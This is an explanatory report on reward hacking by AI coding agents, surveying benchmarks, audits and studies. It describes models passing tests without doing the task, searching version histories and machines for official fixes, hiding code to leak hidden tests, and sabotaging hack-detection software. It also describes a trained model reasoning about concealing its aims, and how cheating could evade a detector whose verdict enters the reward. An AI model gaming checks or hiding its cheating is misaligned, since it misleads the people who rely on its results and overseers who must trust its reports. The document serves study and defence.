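Software is easier to check than a chip layout, because a computer can run a program within seconds and compare its output with the right answer. Companies that train language models to write code therefore use automatic tests as the reward. However, an agent can often produce the result a test checks for without doing the task. Wang and colleagues note that people often assume such tests are safe from reward hacking because they don't depend on anyone's opinion.

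### From a passing test to a reward

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually build its training tasks. They find a bug that programmers have already fixed in a public project, restore the project to its state before the fix, and give the agent a description of the problem. They also keep hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. When the agent finishes, software runs the tests and rewards the agent if they pass.

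Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. This function is supposed to report whether a year is a leap year, and it does so by checking whether 4 divides the year exactly:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose a coding agent is rewarded for writing a leap-year function that passes three tests, which expect "true" for 2000 and 2024 and "false" for 2023. A function that returns "true" for every year divisible by 4 passes all three but is wrong about 2100, which won't be a leap year. A function that lists only 2000 and 2024 as leap years also passes but is wrong about 2028. Both earn the same reward as a correct function. Tests like these also don't measure whether the code is secure, readable or easy to change.

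The incentive to cheat grows with the difficulty of the task. If an agent can solve a task honestly 95% of the time, it gains nothing from a shortcut that passes the tests 90% of the time. But if it can solve the task honestly only 10% of the time, the same shortcut earns nine times as much reward on average, so an agent that discovers it during training will learn to use it.

*hacktrace* (2026) compares 20 such training runs, ten at each of two values of a setting, λ, which appears to control the strength of a countermeasure. With λ at 0, seven runs ended in hacking. On average, those seven passed the visible tests 97% of the time but the full set of tests 1.7% of the time. With λ at 10, two runs ended in hacking, one collapsed and seven stayed honest. The honest runs passed the visible tests 49% of the time and the full set 35% of the time. Someone choosing a model by the visible tests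 alone would therefore have picked one that failed nearly all of the full set.

### How often agents take the shortcut

Estimates of the share of a coding agent's successes that come from reward hacking range from zero to more than half, depending on the model and on what the test environment allows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there, though the tasks were also harder and the supporting software differed.

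Later benchmarks are designed to detect reward hacking. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents tasks that require tools and reports exploit rates from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered coding tasks so that the tests contradict the instructions. An honest agent must fail these tests, so every pass is a case of cheating. They found that leading models cheated frequently and that stronger models generally cheated more.

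*EvilGenie* (2025), by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, found the opposite trend among Anthropic's reasoning models, which hacked less as they became more capable. The researchers could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder problems. All three commercial coding agents they tested hacked on some clearly worded problems, and far more often on the ambiguous ones, of which there were only nine.

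*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests across 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The written specification requires everything the hidden tests check, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets.

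Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. Large gaps were more common on bigger tasks, with the 90th percentile rising by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, produced 2,900 lines that mostly looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

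Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that label is too broad. A program can fail the combined tests because the agent made mistakes while trying to build it properly. This may explain why weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench but generally cheated less in ImpossibleBench. The SpecBench gap is still a good measure of how much passing test results overstate the quality of the software.

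### When the answer is within reach

An agent can also pass by finding the official solution. Scale AI, which created the widely used benchmark SWE-bench Pro, audited passing runs on that benchmark and four others. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports the audit, which used language models to judge 3,810 passing runs. A run counted as a violation only if the record showed that the agent had deliberately used an improper method and that this had affected, or was meant to affect, its grade. The table gives the results for SWE-bench Pro, where a task counts as a violation if any passing attempt at it involved one.

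| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) |

In many violations, the agent read the published fix in the project's version history, which the benchmark still included. Luo and colleagues analysed existing runs, which differed in whether the agent could reach the version history or the internet. The latest models may therefore have had fewer chances to cheat, so the figures don't show that they are more honest. However, comparing different tasks doesn't fully explain the drop for Fable 5.1, because Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

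The judgements are somewhat uncertain. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or a violation, and agreed on 31. The automated judges gave the same labels on all 31, but those were presumably the easier cases.

Gui tested what agents do when they cannot look up the answer. He blocked internet access, removed all later versions from the project histories, and ran nine models three times each on 20 difficult tasks. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, first in the version history and then sometimes across the rest of the machine. On the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, two large open-source projects, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched for the fix on nine. Kimi K2.7 made one attempt, on a task where inspecting installed software was a normal part of the work. Attempts were more common on harder tasks, as would be expected if agents are rewarded for passing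 tests.

Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but he did not train any models to test it. He also chose tasks likely to provoke hacking. He counts listing a computer's system folders as the most serious kind of attempt, although a programmer might do that for honest reasons.

Claude Opus 4.8 made no attempts that Gui counts as hacking, and he concludes that earlier problems with Claude models "have been resolved". An audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding software, suggests that this conclusion was too optimistic and that a model that behaves well in one environment may not behave well in another. According to Luo and colleagues, Cursor examined 731 runs by a version of the same model and found that it looked up the published solution in 57% of them and searched the version history for it in 9%.

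### Misbehaviour that spreads beyond coding

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined whether learning to hack tests changes how a model behaves elsewhere. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing code checks.

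About half of the model's responses to questions about its goals included reasoning about hiding its true aims. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to add a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. This reduced misaligned behaviour at the end of training by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases. The researchers' explanation is that models learn to associate cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing from the text they are first trained on, so a model that learns to cheat against instructions picks up the other kinds too, and permission to cheat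 weakens this association.

The change limits the spread of bad behaviour but does not make the tests a better measure of good code. The study made hacking more likely by telling the model about it and choosing vulnerable tasks, so it does not show how often the same thing would happen in normal training. It still shows that a fault in a coding reward can affect behaviour the reward never measured.

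### Three time horizons for one model

When a model cheats in an evaluation, the fault in the reward also makes the measurement inaccurate. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that the model can complete half the time, not how long the model can keep running. METR gives a model many tasks, fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

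Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each length and cheats on some of them. These figures are invented.

| Time for a person | Honest successes | Cheating | Failures | Success rate if cheating fails | Success rate if cheating is discarded | Success rate if cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 33% | 80% |

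The success rate falls to 50% at a task length of around 9 hours if cheating counts as failure, and at around 27 hours if the evaluator discards attempts that involve cheating. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls to 50%, so any estimate of the horizon has to extrapolate far beyond the longest task.

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

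| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skill it didn't demonstrate and puts the result far outside the range the tasks can measure. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. All three numbers also depend on METR detecting the cheating, and the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

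METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Tests that reject correct code

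Tests can also reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of coding ability, contains 500 problems from public software projects. Experts had checked each problem for fairness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

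In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details missing from the description. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description.

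OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice later in 2026. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Engineers who reviewed them separately judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both reviews could have missed faults in tasks the filter didn't flag.

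Some of these tasks were too easy because their tests accepted incomplete solutions. Excluding those, about 23–25% of the benchmark still had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, according to the two reviews. A model that failed all of these tasks could score at most about 77%, so the best model must have passed some of them. It may have guessed what the tests required, but it could also have remembered the original fix or found it in the version history.

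Wrongly rejecting some solutions therefore doesn't offset wrongly accepting others. A test that requires a function name missing from the task description rejects an honest solution but accepts a copy of the official one. Using such a test as a reward trains the agent to find or remember the answer instead of working it out.

OpenAI has an interest in these findings, since it sells models that the benchmarks measure and could blame low scores on bad tests. But the audits also cast doubt on its own high scores, and others had found problems too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from version histories. Scale AI confirmed the copying in an audit of its own benchmark.

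### From passing code to useful software

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked open-source maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review AI-written solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some human-written fixes. Besides checking that code works, maintainers care whether it fits the rest of the project and whether others can understand it.

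This does not mean that half of the agents' work was useless, because the agents had no chance to revise their code after comments from the maintainers, as a human programmer normally would. The study also covers models from 2024 and 2025. But a benchmark score that counts every passing solution as finished work will overstate how much usable software an agent produces.

Field data show a similar gap on a larger scale. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. There was no corresponding rise in downloads. Reward hacking is one possible reason. Another is that people still have to decide what to build, review the code and persuade others to use it, and faster coding does little to speed up those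 steps. Whatever the reason, a company that measured its progress by lines of code or completed changes would overestimate its gains.

### What hidden tests, repairs and detectors can do

Hiding the tests stops an agent from fitting its code to them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes one agent that shaped a program's logic around the settings in a visible test, which could make the program fail in other conditions. But the tasks in Gui's experiment used hidden tests, and the agents looked for the official solution instead. Hidden tests also can't reward aspects of the code that they don't check.

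Tests that demand a particular design reject correct alternatives, but loosening them to allow any design may let incomplete work pass. Engineers can look for both faults by running the tests on several correct solutions and several flawed ones, though this takes time. The OpenAI audits show that even carefully built benchmarks can contain many errors.

Developers can also remove the answer from the agent's environment, but Luo and colleagues show that blocking the route one agent used isn't enough. In one task, they removed the official solution from the version history, which stopped the original cheat. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. After they removed that copy, one of four further attempts passed honestly and none cheated.

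In another task, three models had downloaded a published description of a robot instead of reconstructing it from the supplied files. After the researchers blocked internet access, one of nine attempts succeeded honestly and the rest failed, which showed how difficult the task was. Luo and colleagues tested their repairs on only three tasks, and a more capable agent might find shortcuts that these agents missed. Blocking internet access also makes the tests less like normal programming, which often involves looking things up.

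Another approach is to have a second model check the records of agents' runs for cheating. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports how well AI judges did this on a collection of runs in which researchers had told agents to hack. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the judges caught 82% of the hacks when they could see the instruction to cheat and the agent's written reasoning, 62% without the instruction, and 44% when they could see only the agent's actions.

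Even at the middle figure, most alarms could be false. If 20 of 1,000 runs involve hacking, a judge that catches 62% of hacks would flag about 12 hacks and 49 honest runs. Belenky and colleagues trained a much smaller detector that they estimate costs about a ten-thousandth as much per run. It caught 83% of hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning, but a version trained without the reasoning caught only 23%.

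This reliance on reasoning is a weakness if developers include the detector's verdict in the reward. An agent could then get more reward by cheating without mentioning it, and the detector would become another proxy to hack. METR praises OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, since doing so would have pushed the model to hide its intentions. METR also finds it reassuring in one respect that the model cheated fairly openly, because this suggests that OpenAI could notice worse behaviour. METR warns that if a future model cheated much less, evaluators would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to tell whether it had become more honest or just better at avoiding detection.
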